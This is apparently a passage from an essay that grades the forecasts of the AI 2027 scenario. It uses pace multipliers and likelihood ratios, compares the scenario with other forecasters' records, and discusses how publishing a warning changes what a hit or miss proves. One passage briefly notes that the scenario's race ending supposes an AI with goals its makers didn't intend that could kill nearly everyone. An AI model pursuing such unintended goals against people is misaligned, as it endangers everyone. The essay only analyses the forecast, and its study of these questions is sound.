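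The numbers are invented, but they show where the dispute about probabilities matters. A planner who refuses to use probabilities can still calculate regret, as Wack did with his phantoms. The senator's maximum regret is 15 points for passing the law, 25 for waiting and 85 for doing nothing. If she picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, she will pass the law even when the race has a 1% chance, although doing nothing would then have an expected loss of 1 point, compared with 15 for passing the law.

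She can also use probabilities to decide when to change her mind. If she accepts Lifland's earlier estimate of about 20% for full automation of coding by the end of 2027, she should write the standard and wait. If she believes the group's latest forecasts, which are back at 2027, and thinks a theft attempt is likely, she is probably above the upper threshold. She should now drop the "Plateau" scenario, in which progress has largely stalled by late 2026, from her table. Sets of scenarios need this sort of pruning, and Wilkinson and Kupers describe Shell discarding old ones for a similar reason.

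### "It made people think"

The most common defence of a scenario that got things wrong is that it made people think. *Negotiating future climates for public policy* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008) counts teaching and motivating people among the legitimate uses of climate scenarios, alongside practical uses such as engineering design. The defence may well be true, but no result could refute it, because a defender can say the scenario made people think whether or not they changed their plans. It also applies whatever readers conclude, even if they finish *AI 2027* convinced that America should race harder.

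Wack counted the parts of Shell that were acting on the 1972 scenarios, found too few, and concluded that the work had failed to change behaviour. In a 1985 article, he recalls telling a futurist that a set of six scenarios was "beautifully written" but "impenetrable", and that managers wouldn't know what to do with it.

An author can make it possible to test whether a scenario improves decisions by naming, before publication, some of its intended readers, a decision they face, and what they would do if the scenario had no effect. Readers can test themselves by writing down their choice and their reasons before they start, then again a month after finishing. They should record their reasons because, as Phadnis and colleagues suggest, a scenario may improve someone's reasons for a choice without changing the choice. If neither has changed, the scenario was only entertainment for that reader.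 If the choice has changed, someone still has to judge whether the new one was better given what people knew at the time. Scenarios influenced Shell's nuclear purchase, but they probably didn't make it a better decision by that standard.

### Anchoring on the single story

A scenario can also change decisions too much. The experts at the port saw one scenario for a morning, and it shifted their opinions of real projects. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes lab and field studies in which managers and students saw a real but one-sided view of the business world. This dramatically changed how they saw the future and the scenarios they then wrote. *AI 2027* reached far more people than any workshop, and most of them read no other scenario to compare it with.

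The harm from anchoring on a single date is easiest to see in decisions with long lead times. Suppose a foundation was deciding in early 2026 whether to pay for a four-year doctoral programme in AI safety. The programme would look pointless to someone anchored on 2027, since its first graduates would arrive in 2030. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then December 2030, so by his estimate they had roughly an even chance of finishing before AGI. The forecasts have since moved earlier, which makes the programme a worse bet, but the foundation should consider the whole range of dates with either set of forecasts.

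Wack's phantom scenarios are an easy remedy. Before acting on *AI 2027*, a reader can move its 2027 chapters to 2032, keep everything else the same, and see which plans still look sensible. The reader can then try the opposite and suppose that the leap is already under way and nobody outside the company knows. A plan that looks good only on the published dates depends on the timing, which is the part of the story its authors were least sure of.

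## Grading the predictions that have come due

As of December 2026, most of the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 and 2026 have come due. The fixed claims are the easiest to grade, because nobody can excuse a miss by saying that the warning worked. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and published the spreadsheet, so anyone can check the grades or redo them.

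### The pace multiplier

Grading predictions only as hits or misses loses information. If a scenario predicts a milestone for June and a company reaches it in August, the prediction was wrong, but much closer than one whose milestone is still years away. So the group calculated a *pace multiplier* for each measure, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as predicted.

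OpenAI, for example, was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that leading AI companies would reach $500 billion in June, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so its valuation grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace (2 ÷ 6). The group's own method gave 0.44, the figure Eli Lifland cited in a discussion on Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI.

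If the real figure falls short of the predicted one, a grader can compare the actual gain with the predicted gain. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

A short delay lowers the multiplier more soon after publication than it does later. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". Mid-August was only four and a half months after AI 2027 was published, so a delay of six weeks gives a pace of 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75. The same delay on a prediction for mid-June 2027 would give 0.95, so early grades are noisier than later ones.

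### The grades for 2025

Overall, the group found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. But OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current monthly revenue times twelve) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the group's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies don't publish these figures, so the group was very unsure. Time horizons for coding were on schedule according to the group's model, but not according to the curve it had drawn incorrectly.

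The lowest grade, 17%, went to *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter writer at Second Thoughts pointed out this low score and considered uplift the most important part of the forecast. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the score was misleading. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its study finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and they later decided that they had overestimated uplift from the start.

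An invented example shows how much the choice of starting figure matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI already speeds up research by 10% and predicts 25% by the end of the year. Later evidence shows that the true figure was 2% at the start and 12.5% at the end. The speed-up grew by 10.5 points instead of 15, which is 70% of the predicted pace. Measured from the forecaster's original 10%, it grew by only 2.5 points, which is 17% of the predicted pace.

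A co-author, replying to readers of the AI Futures Project review, said that uplift was "arguably" graded "unfairly harshly". That seems right about speed, but the low grade still reflects a real error, because research that AI barely speeds up has further to go before it reaches the runaway progress of the story's 2027 chapters.

The AI 2027 team also checked the scenario's 2025 chapters and judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. Personal assistants that could order a meal or book a trip appeared in mid-2025 and struggled to find users, as in the scenario. Specialised coding agents did much better, and Anthropic reported in September that Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

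### From a pace to a date

A pace can be turned into a forecast by stretching the story's calendar. *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal, and the group uses this formula:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the story − 2025.25) ÷ pace

In the story, takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, those intervals become about 32 and 51 months, so takeoff begins in December 2027 and ends in June 2029. The table repeats the calculation for the other paces the group has reported.

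| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category, February 2026 | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February 2026 | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Revised headline, July 2026 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range, August 2026 | March 2027 | April 2028 |

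The predicted start of takeoff differs by more than a year between the top and bottom rows. Part of the difference comes from new evidence, but much of it comes from how the group averaged the same evidence.

The projected start of takeoff also depends on which milestone marks it. The group starts takeoff with the full automation of coding in January 2027, which becomes August 2027 at a pace of 0.75. Starting instead with the arrival of the story's superhuman coder in March 2027 gives November 2027 at the same pace.

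Stretching the calendar also assumes that the pace will stay the same. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to slow because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly. Allowing for this in their forecasting model moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. There is even less reason to apply the multiplier to the length of the takeoff, which depends on how much faster research goes once AI does it. OpenAI's revenue and a test score from 2025 provide little evidence about that.

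Kokotajlo gave the method a small role in his own forecast. In August, he moved his date for automated coding one month earlier because the pace estimate had risen to about 0.75.

### Choices that move the grade

The average in the February review depends heavily on how it is calculated. The headline figure came from averaging within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66% depending on the details. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

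The gap exists because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. If all seven had a pace of 0.95 and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, had a pace of 0.57, the average prediction would score 0.75, but the average of the five categories would be only 0.65. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because its main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power makes an AI, and it can track capability directly. That is a good reason, and the choice also gave the project the less flattering figure, but readers should still see both.

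The latest full set of grades came out on 16 August 2026. The AI Futures Project now put the pace at 70–90%, again depending on the measures and the method. But it had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal models. Removing old claims is sensible when newer ones cover the same ground, but these removals included SWE-bench, one of the worst misses, and computing grades that were among the best. The rise from 65% therefore reflects both a change in the pace of AI progress and changes to the grading, and the headline figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

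The group's largest error in August was about public awareness of AI. The survey it had chosen to track showed no progress, although the authors felt that people were talking about AI far more than a year before. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one reader trusted the survey over the authors' impression, since they mostly hear from people who already follow the subject. The authors agreed that a stranger should do the same. But they relayed another objection, that public awareness doesn't affect the speed of AI progress, so it shouldn't count towards a date.

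Both points are right, so the scenario should get two grades. One covers the scenario as a whole and counts the public's indifference as a miss. The other covers the pace of the technology and should not take public opinion into account.

Scores on single measures have swung a lot. Valuation scored 0.44 in the February review but was roughly on schedule a few months later, when leading companies were approaching the $1 trillion that the story gives for April 2026. The autumn update to the group's forecasts put AI's effect on research about five months ahead of the story some 18 months after publication, a pace of roughly 1.3. More or less the same measure had scored 17% in February, and it may swing back.

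### Worn-out tests and generous graders

SWE-bench Verified was a poor measure of progress by the time the result was known. A score of 85% was already close to the ceiling, because according to the research group Epoch AI, all the models it had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, and perhaps 5–10% of the problems were faulty. A reader of the February review reported that OpenAI had since stopped recommending the test because models had seen some of the solutions in training. The same reader cited METR's finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed. A scenario's benchmark prediction can therefore fail because progress is slow or because few fair problems remain unsolved. A grader should write down a replacement test before the old one stops being useful, because anyone choosing it afterwards will already know which test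 makes the forecast look best.

Self-grading is the more obvious worry. The review doesn't seem to have been lenient on the numerical predictions, but readers found some of the verbal grades generous. It counted the story's bioweapon claims as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A commenter replied that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and that a company's caution is weak evidence of what its model can do.

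Outside reviews help less than their number suggests, since several of them borrow the group's figures. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent record of 53 predictions kept by someone who works on AI in Hamburg, uses the group's grading as one of its reference points. Its scorecard from April 2026 reads:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
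| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's author adds up the first three rows and reports that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, are confirmed, ahead or on track. From the same table, with equally correct arithmetic, a sceptic could report 26% by counting only the confirmed predictions, and an enthusiast could report 87% (27 of 31) by leaving out those that are "emerging" or untestable.

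Claims that are vague or already true push scores up. The authors admitted that one long passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it, and called it "an easy one". Another passage describes models as "frequently updated". One reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave it a B, while the authors were satisfied by several releases that probably shared one base model. Neither reading is wrong, because the text doesn't define "frequently".

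Graders can also be generous in a looser way, by matching an event to whichever passage suits it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security holes by itself, an ability that was mostly a by-product of learning to code. *AI 2027 Tracker* compares this with Agent-2, a model that appears in early 2027 in the story, and concludes that the event happened about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), written by a forecaster who had contributed to the original timelines forecast, compares it with a sentence about Agent-1 in the chapter for late 2025, which would make it a few months late.

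FutureSearch also compares the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in February 2026 with a line about companies sidelining "AI safety sympathizers" among their own staff. The political mood is similar, but a government punishing a company differs from a company dismissing employees. The FutureSearch forecaster concedes that a story is hard to score for accuracy, and moved the group's own forecast for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031.

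### How earlier scenarios scored

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, can be checked over a longer period. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024. It finds 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The published totals for the last two categories are eight and six, but the rows add up to nine and seven.) The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

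The review handles easy claims well. It scores each prediction for correctness, from 0 to 2, and for difficulty, from 1 (generally known at the time) to 5 (no trend to go on), then multiplies the two. A prediction that "the hype is building" therefore can't score as high as one about the size of the largest training run in 2024, which Kokotajlo got about right three years ahead. The predictions he got flatly wrong were all risky ones, with a difficulty of at least 3.

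The scores are still rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, mostly going by intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland. The grader also had an AI model, o3-mini, score the predictions without web search. Its correctness scores differed from the human's by 0.75 on average, on a scale that only goes up to 2, and it graded a prediction about 2030 that had not yet come due.

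Kokotajlo describes the same pattern himself. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he claimed credit for predicting the steps from text predictors to chatbots and then to agents. He was wrong that new chip factories would end the shortage in 2024, and wrong about AI companions that play video games with their users, which turned out to cost too much. He said he had basically missed on AI propaganda, then added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but a forecaster shouldn't get credit for an effect nobody can detect.

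*Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between America and China. *How did Leo do?* (2026) reports a review of its predictions, done mostly by Anthropic's Claude in March 2026. The clearest miss was on revenue, which Aschenbrenner had predicted would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The best available figure was $60 billion. One reader objected that it wasn't yet April, so the prediction wasn't due. It would have been better to wait, because by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion, and the prediction may have come true, depending on whose revenue it covered.

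Readers of the same review noticed that it said too little about China, although the race was central to the essay. One saw no sign of an arms race, while others thought Chinese companies had become more competitive without much of a push from their government. The reviewer added a section in response. Another reader scored the claims separately and judged three on track, two still open and one wrong. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fade. Graders start with numbers because they are easy to grade, and can end up with a precise score for the parts of an argument that matter least.

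*AI 2027* has the same gap. Its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", has the Chinese government pulling the country's AI research together. The group thinks it would probably have heard by now if this had happened. The 70–90% figure leaves out this probable miss because it covers only quantitative predictions.

### How other forecasters did

A score of 65% or 75% means little without comparing it with what other people predicted. The closest comparison is a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

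| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

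Like the scenario, the survey overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. Its revenue forecast was much less accurate than the scenario's. The survey's median for three companies combined was lower than the $18 billion that *AI 2027* forecast for one, though *AI 2027* was written later and could start from newer figures.

Other groups did worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, which they passed in July with over $100 billion. *AI 2027* predicted $38 billion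 for its leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, relying on the group's own figure of 70–90%.

The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

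Some predictions of very fast progress were also wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a bet on AGI by the end of 2025 and a forecast that gave a 60% chance to an OpenAI model solving a Millennium problem that year. If we only count hits, the Millennium forecast is as wrong as one that put the event in 2054. But the event came about nine months after the 2025 deadline and 28 years before 2054. Measuring errors in time, as the pace multiplier does, keeps that difference.

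The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% hit rate, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Kokotajlo's 54% from 2021 looks good by comparison, since his claims were difficult and made one to three years ahead. The two sets of graders may not have been equally strict, though.

### The part nobody has graded

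A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work and then research. Accurate predictions in the first story don't show that the second will follow.

The survey supports this objection. People who expected machines to match humans at every job by 2030 scored only slightly worse than people who expected it later. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores lead to. The newsletter's writer thinks the rival views don't diverge much until AI is already very strong. Lifland disagrees and expects useful evidence before then, but he worries that it won't change people's minds because none of it will be decisive.

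The race ending needs five things, and the published grades mainly provide evidence about the first, AI taking over AI research. They provide a little about the second, how much faster research then goes. They provide almost none about the other three: whether the AI will have goals that its makers didn't intend, whether the people in charge will use it anyway, and whether it could kill nearly everyone. One reader of the February review pointed out that "aligned" is so far a claim that hasn't been measured.

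Getting most of the inputs right isn't enough if one important input is wrong. The same discussion quotes Scott Alexander's look back at an influential forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who used estimates of the human brain's computation to predict when transformative AI could be trained. She came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing power. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes training about four times as efficient, and 200% a year makes it 243 times as efficient.

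When Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the record of his 2021 scenario should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the newer scenario looks fewer years ahead but has to predict more changes in the technology. The 2021 scenario also became less accurate the further ahead it looked, and it never had to predict a leap like the one *AI 2027* forecasts for 2027.

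The group warned in February that the evidence available by the end of 2026 probably wouldn't settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Time horizons show why. A typical 2027 run of its old model needs AI to handle coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of this year, at an 80% success rate. Its newer model needs tasks of about a year. Todd thought in October that AI was on track for about six hours. That is a twentieth of 120, but the two are only about ten months apart on the group's 2025 curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Whether the forecast looks badly wrong or modestly late therefore depends on whether one accepts that curve.

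A clearer test is the prediction in *AI 2027* that by September 2027 algorithms will be improving about fifty times faster than they would without AI. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that would happen in June 2028. If AI has automated coding by then and research is going only two or three times faster, as the Inference reviewer expected, the second half of the scenario will have been wrong, however accurate the first half was.

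## What a hit or a miss proves once the warning has been published

Checking whether AI is speeding up research fiftyfold by mid-2028 is a clear test of *AI 2027* only if nobody reacts to the prediction. If a government reads the scenario and restricts automated research in time, the speed-up won't happen, and the miss will be poor evidence about whether the authors understood AI. What an outcome proves depends on how likely it was if their theory was right, compared with how likely it was if the theory was wrong, and both estimates must account for how people might react to the prediction.

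*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes an example that the philosopher Roger Buck gave in 1963. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the forecast and use so much of their land for other things that the glut never appears, and the price may even rise a little. The forecast was wrong, though the economist may have understood the wheat market perfectly.

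### Strong and weak effects of publication

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if publishing it is enough to change whether it comes true, and *weakly reflexive* if publishing it changes the probability of the event.

Very few real predictions meet the strong definition. In one of Kopec's examples, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have decided, and ten undecided voters plan to toss coins. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of one in 1,024. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, which prompts 18 people who had meant to stay at home to vote for him. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith's chance is one in 1,024. The announcement made Jones almost certain to win, but it isn't strongly reflexive, because all ten coins could still have favoured Smith.

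Kopec measures what an outcome proves by its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio above 1 favours the theory, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the outcome is no evidence either way. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by the ratio, so someone who starts at even odds and sees an outcome with a ratio of 3 ends at three to one, or 75%.

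Suppose an economist with a worthless theory predicts that Merton's sound bank will fail, and the prediction guarantees a run that ruins it. The probability of failure is then 1 whether the theory is true or false, because the depositors are reacting to the announcement. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the collapse is no evidence for the theory. Similarly, if a warning is certain to prevent what it predicts, the probability that nothing happens is 1 whether or not the theory behind it is right, so the fact that nothing happened is no evidence for or against the theory.

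Weak cases are more complicated. Kopec imagines three voters, A, B and C, who choose between candidates X and Y by tossing coins. An analyst theorizes that A will vote for X and so predicts that X will win. If nobody hears the prediction and A votes for X, X loses only if B and C both toss tails, so X has a 3/4 chance of winning. If A votes for Y, X wins only if B and C both toss heads, a 1/4 chance. X's victory is therefore three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. Kopec then has the analyst announce the prediction over a loudspeaker and considers three ways the voters might react.

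| Reaction to the announcement | Chance X wins if the theory is true | Chance X wins if it is false | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, because nobody hears it | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 | 75% |
| B votes for X regardless | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| A votes first, and B and C back X if A chose Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 43% |
| A votes first, and B and C back X if A chose X | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 80% |

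All three reactions make X more likely to win. But X's victory becomes weaker evidence for the theory under one reaction, evidence against it under another, and stronger evidence for it under the last. So a grader who knows that a prediction helped bring about its own success also has to know whether people would have reacted differently if the theory had been false.

*AI 2027* forecasts a 10,000-person protest in Washington, and publishing that forecast could change what such a protest shows. Suppose the forecast rests on the theory that the public is angry about AI. If activists who have read the story recruit marchers equally hard whatever the public feels, a large protest is weaker evidence of anger. If they pay for coaches and hotels only when the public is indifferent, a large protest could be evidence against anger. If they just announce a march, and people come only if they are already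 angry, a large protest is stronger evidence of anger than it would have been without the story.

### A warning that readers act on

Suppose a theory predicts a disaster by a certain date, and nobody acts to prevent it. If the theory is right, there is a 0.3 chance that the date passes without one. If it is wrong, the chance is 0.95, because something else could still cause a disaster. If the date then passes without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or 0.32, and someone who began at even odds should now give the theory a 24% chance of being right.

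Now suppose the author publishes a warning, and readers often respond well enough to prevent the disaster. If the theory is right, the chance of a year without a disaster rises from 0.3 to 0.8. If it is wrong, the chance stays at 0.95, because there was nothing to prevent. The likelihood ratio is now 0.84, so a year without a disaster lowers the theory's probability only from 50% to 46%. If the warning had not been published, the same year would have lowered it to 24%.

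A grader can recover much of the test's value by checking whether anyone responded to the warning. For example, there might be an 80% chance that readers respond, whether or not the theory is right. If the theory is right, the chance of a quiet outcome might be 0.3 without a response and 0.925 with one, which gives the overall 0.8 (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.925). Readers may or may not respond, and the outcome may or may not be quiet, so there are four possible results.

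| Result | Chance if the theory is right | Chance if it is wrong | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response, no disaster | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Response, no disaster | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 49% |
| No response, disaster | 0.14 | 0.01 | 14 | 93% |
| Response, disaster | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 60% |

A year without the predicted harm counts against the theory as heavily as if the warning had never been published, provided nobody responded to it. If people did respond, the year is almost no evidence either way, and both the author and the critics should admit that.

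A response can also be evidence that the warning was right, because officials sometimes check a warning before acting on it and are more likely to act if the danger is real. If they respond 80% of the time when the theory is right and 40% when it is wrong, a response followed by a quiet year is about 1.9 times as likely if the theory is right, which raises a 50% probability that it is right to 66%. This holds only if the officials looked at evidence of their own. If they acted because the story was gripping, they would have been just as likely to act on an equally gripping false one, so their response is not evidence for the theory.

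Even if readers didn't act on the warning, a miss can be weak evidence against a forecaster whose scenario moved faster than he expected events to. In the comments on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a critic's list of rival forecasts, an *AI 2027* co-author agreed with most of the critic's predictions as a description of his own median case. The story had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed. Suppose he gave a 20% chance to events moving at least as fast as the story, and the critic gave 2%. If events move more slowly, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.98, or 0.82, and someone who had thought each forecaster equally likely to be right would lower the co-author's probability only from 50% to 45%. If events keep up with the story, the ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.02, or 10, and his probability would rise to 91%.

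This test could help the author's case much more than hurt it, because he gave a 20% chance to an event that others consider almost impossible. The group has since moved its forecasts back to 2027, which exposes it to a more damaging miss. If the forecast were 60% instead of 20%, slower progress would have a likelihood ratio of 0.41 and would cut even odds to 29%, provided that nobody had deliberately slowed the research.

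### Whether a public forecast can be right at all

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that public economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. If the forecaster allowed for their reaction, they would react to the new forecast too, and so on without end. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how machine learning handles this problem, describes the answer that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in 1954.

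Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could get the answer right in private. They then proved that a correct public forecast also exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and changes without jumps as the announced figure changes. Take a forecast between 0% and 100%. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true figure must be at or above the announcement, and if the forecaster announces 100%, it must be at or below it. Because the true figure changes without jumps, the two must be equal at some announcement between 0% and 100%. For the town that spends more on its dike when the forecast is worse, they are equal at 40%.

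Buck thought the theorem depended on the forecaster making one correction after another until the forecasts settled down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, replied that he had misunderstood it. An accurate forecast can exist even if repeated corrections never reach it. Suppose the town reacts more strongly, so that the true flood risk is 90% minus one and a half times the announced figure, and never below zero. An announcement of 36% is exactly right. But if the forecaster starts by announcing 50%, the true risk becomes 15%. Announcing 15% then raises it to 67.5%, announcing 67.5% lowers it to zero, and announcing zero raises it to 90%. After that, the corrections alternate between 90% and zero forever.

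To publish a forecast that stays correct, forecasters must know how people will react to it, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters may never learn this, even if a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that some otherwise well-behaved model economies have no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

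Palacio-Vera also shows why some hits deserve suspicion. When people do whatever they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a forecast everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have made a correct forecast in private. An arms race may work the same way, though the model describes very large numbers of small actors and an AI race has only a few big ones.

More than one public forecast may also be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) addresses a problem Kopec had left open, how to score probabilities that change their own outcomes. A common method, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a 5% forecast of war would make the true risk 5%, a 50% forecast would make it 50%, and a 95% forecast would make it 95%.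 The expected penalty is 0.0475 for the 5% and 95% forecasts and 0.25 for the 50% forecast. A forecaster who cared only about the score would be as happy to announce a 95% risk of war as a 5% risk, and would prefer either to 50%, so accuracy alone is a poor target for someone whose forecasts affect events.

### Where Harel thinks prediction fails

Harel accepts the theorem's logic but doubts that its conditions often hold. He sorts self-defeating reactions into three kinds, by whether a forecaster could foresee them and whether the people reacting want to prove the forecast wrong.

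A *weak* reaction, like that of Buck's farmers, is foreseeable and not meant to discredit the forecaster. A correct public forecast may exist in such cases, but not if the outcome jumps. Harel mentions shoppers who will pay $39.99 for something but not $40, and governments may have similar thresholds. Suppose a government will ban a dangerous kind of AI research only if forecasters put the risk at 30% or more, and that the risk is 10% with the ban and 50% without it. Any forecast below 30% will be too low because there will be no ban, and any forecast of 30% or more will be too high because there will be one. No single figure can be right, but a forecaster who publishes both conditional figures will be right about both.

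A *strong* reaction is one that nobody could have foreseen, because it is creative. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a way to stop it. Harel concludes that a correct public prediction is never possible in such cases. That seems too strong for probabilistic forecasts, because a physicist who can't foresee the invention can still say there is perhaps a 10% chance that somebody will invent something in time. Harel also concedes that inventors can surprise forecasters even when no prediction prompts them.

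A *vicious* reaction aims to make the forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to matching coins when one player has to show a coin first, and they thought it rare in practice. Harel is less sure, and imagines wheat growers who are unhappy with a government price and deliberately grow less than the ministry's economist predicted, so that the economist looks incompetent and the minister raises the price. He suspects that companies sometimes cause shortages under price controls for this reason, but admits that this would be hard to verify because they would hide it.

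A company that held back a model for a month to make *AI 2027* look wrong would be vicious in this sense, but people who prevent an AI disaster in order to stay alive are not, however much they dislike the forecast. Such small delays do a company little harm, which is another reason to measure how late a prediction came true instead of marking it wrong.

### The case for treating it as ordinary bias

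Cejka (2022), in *Reflexivity of Predictions as a Statistical Bias*, agrees with Kopec that publication can change what an outcome proves, but argues that this is only a form of statistical bias, which standard econometric methods can in principle remove. For example, an economist could send the wheat forecast to farmers in randomly chosen districts, measure how much less wheat they plant than farmers elsewhere, and then correct for that reaction when testing the theory. The table of responses and disasters above does something similar.

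This works less well for a warning that everybody hears about an event that can happen only once, because there are no other districts to compare it with. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which is about prediction markets, describes a smaller version of the problem. If a market gives one candidate an 85% chance and the other wins, the market may have been wrong, or the forecast may have kept the favourite's supporters at home. Telling these apart requires knowing how the vote would have gone without the market, which election results alone don't show.

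Harel suggests a partial test of whether a prediction failed because people reacted to it. He would check whether the same theory predicted the same thing correctly before people came to believe it. If the earlier predictions also failed, people's reaction is a poor excuse for the later failure. Nobody can apply this test to an AI takeoff, since there hasn't been one before. The nearest substitutes are claims about things readers could hardly affect, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which had far fewer readers than *AI 2027*. Where those were wrong, readers' reactions are unlikely to be the reason. It is hard to believe, for example, that progress in 2025 fell short of the predicted pace because AI companies had read *AI 2027*.

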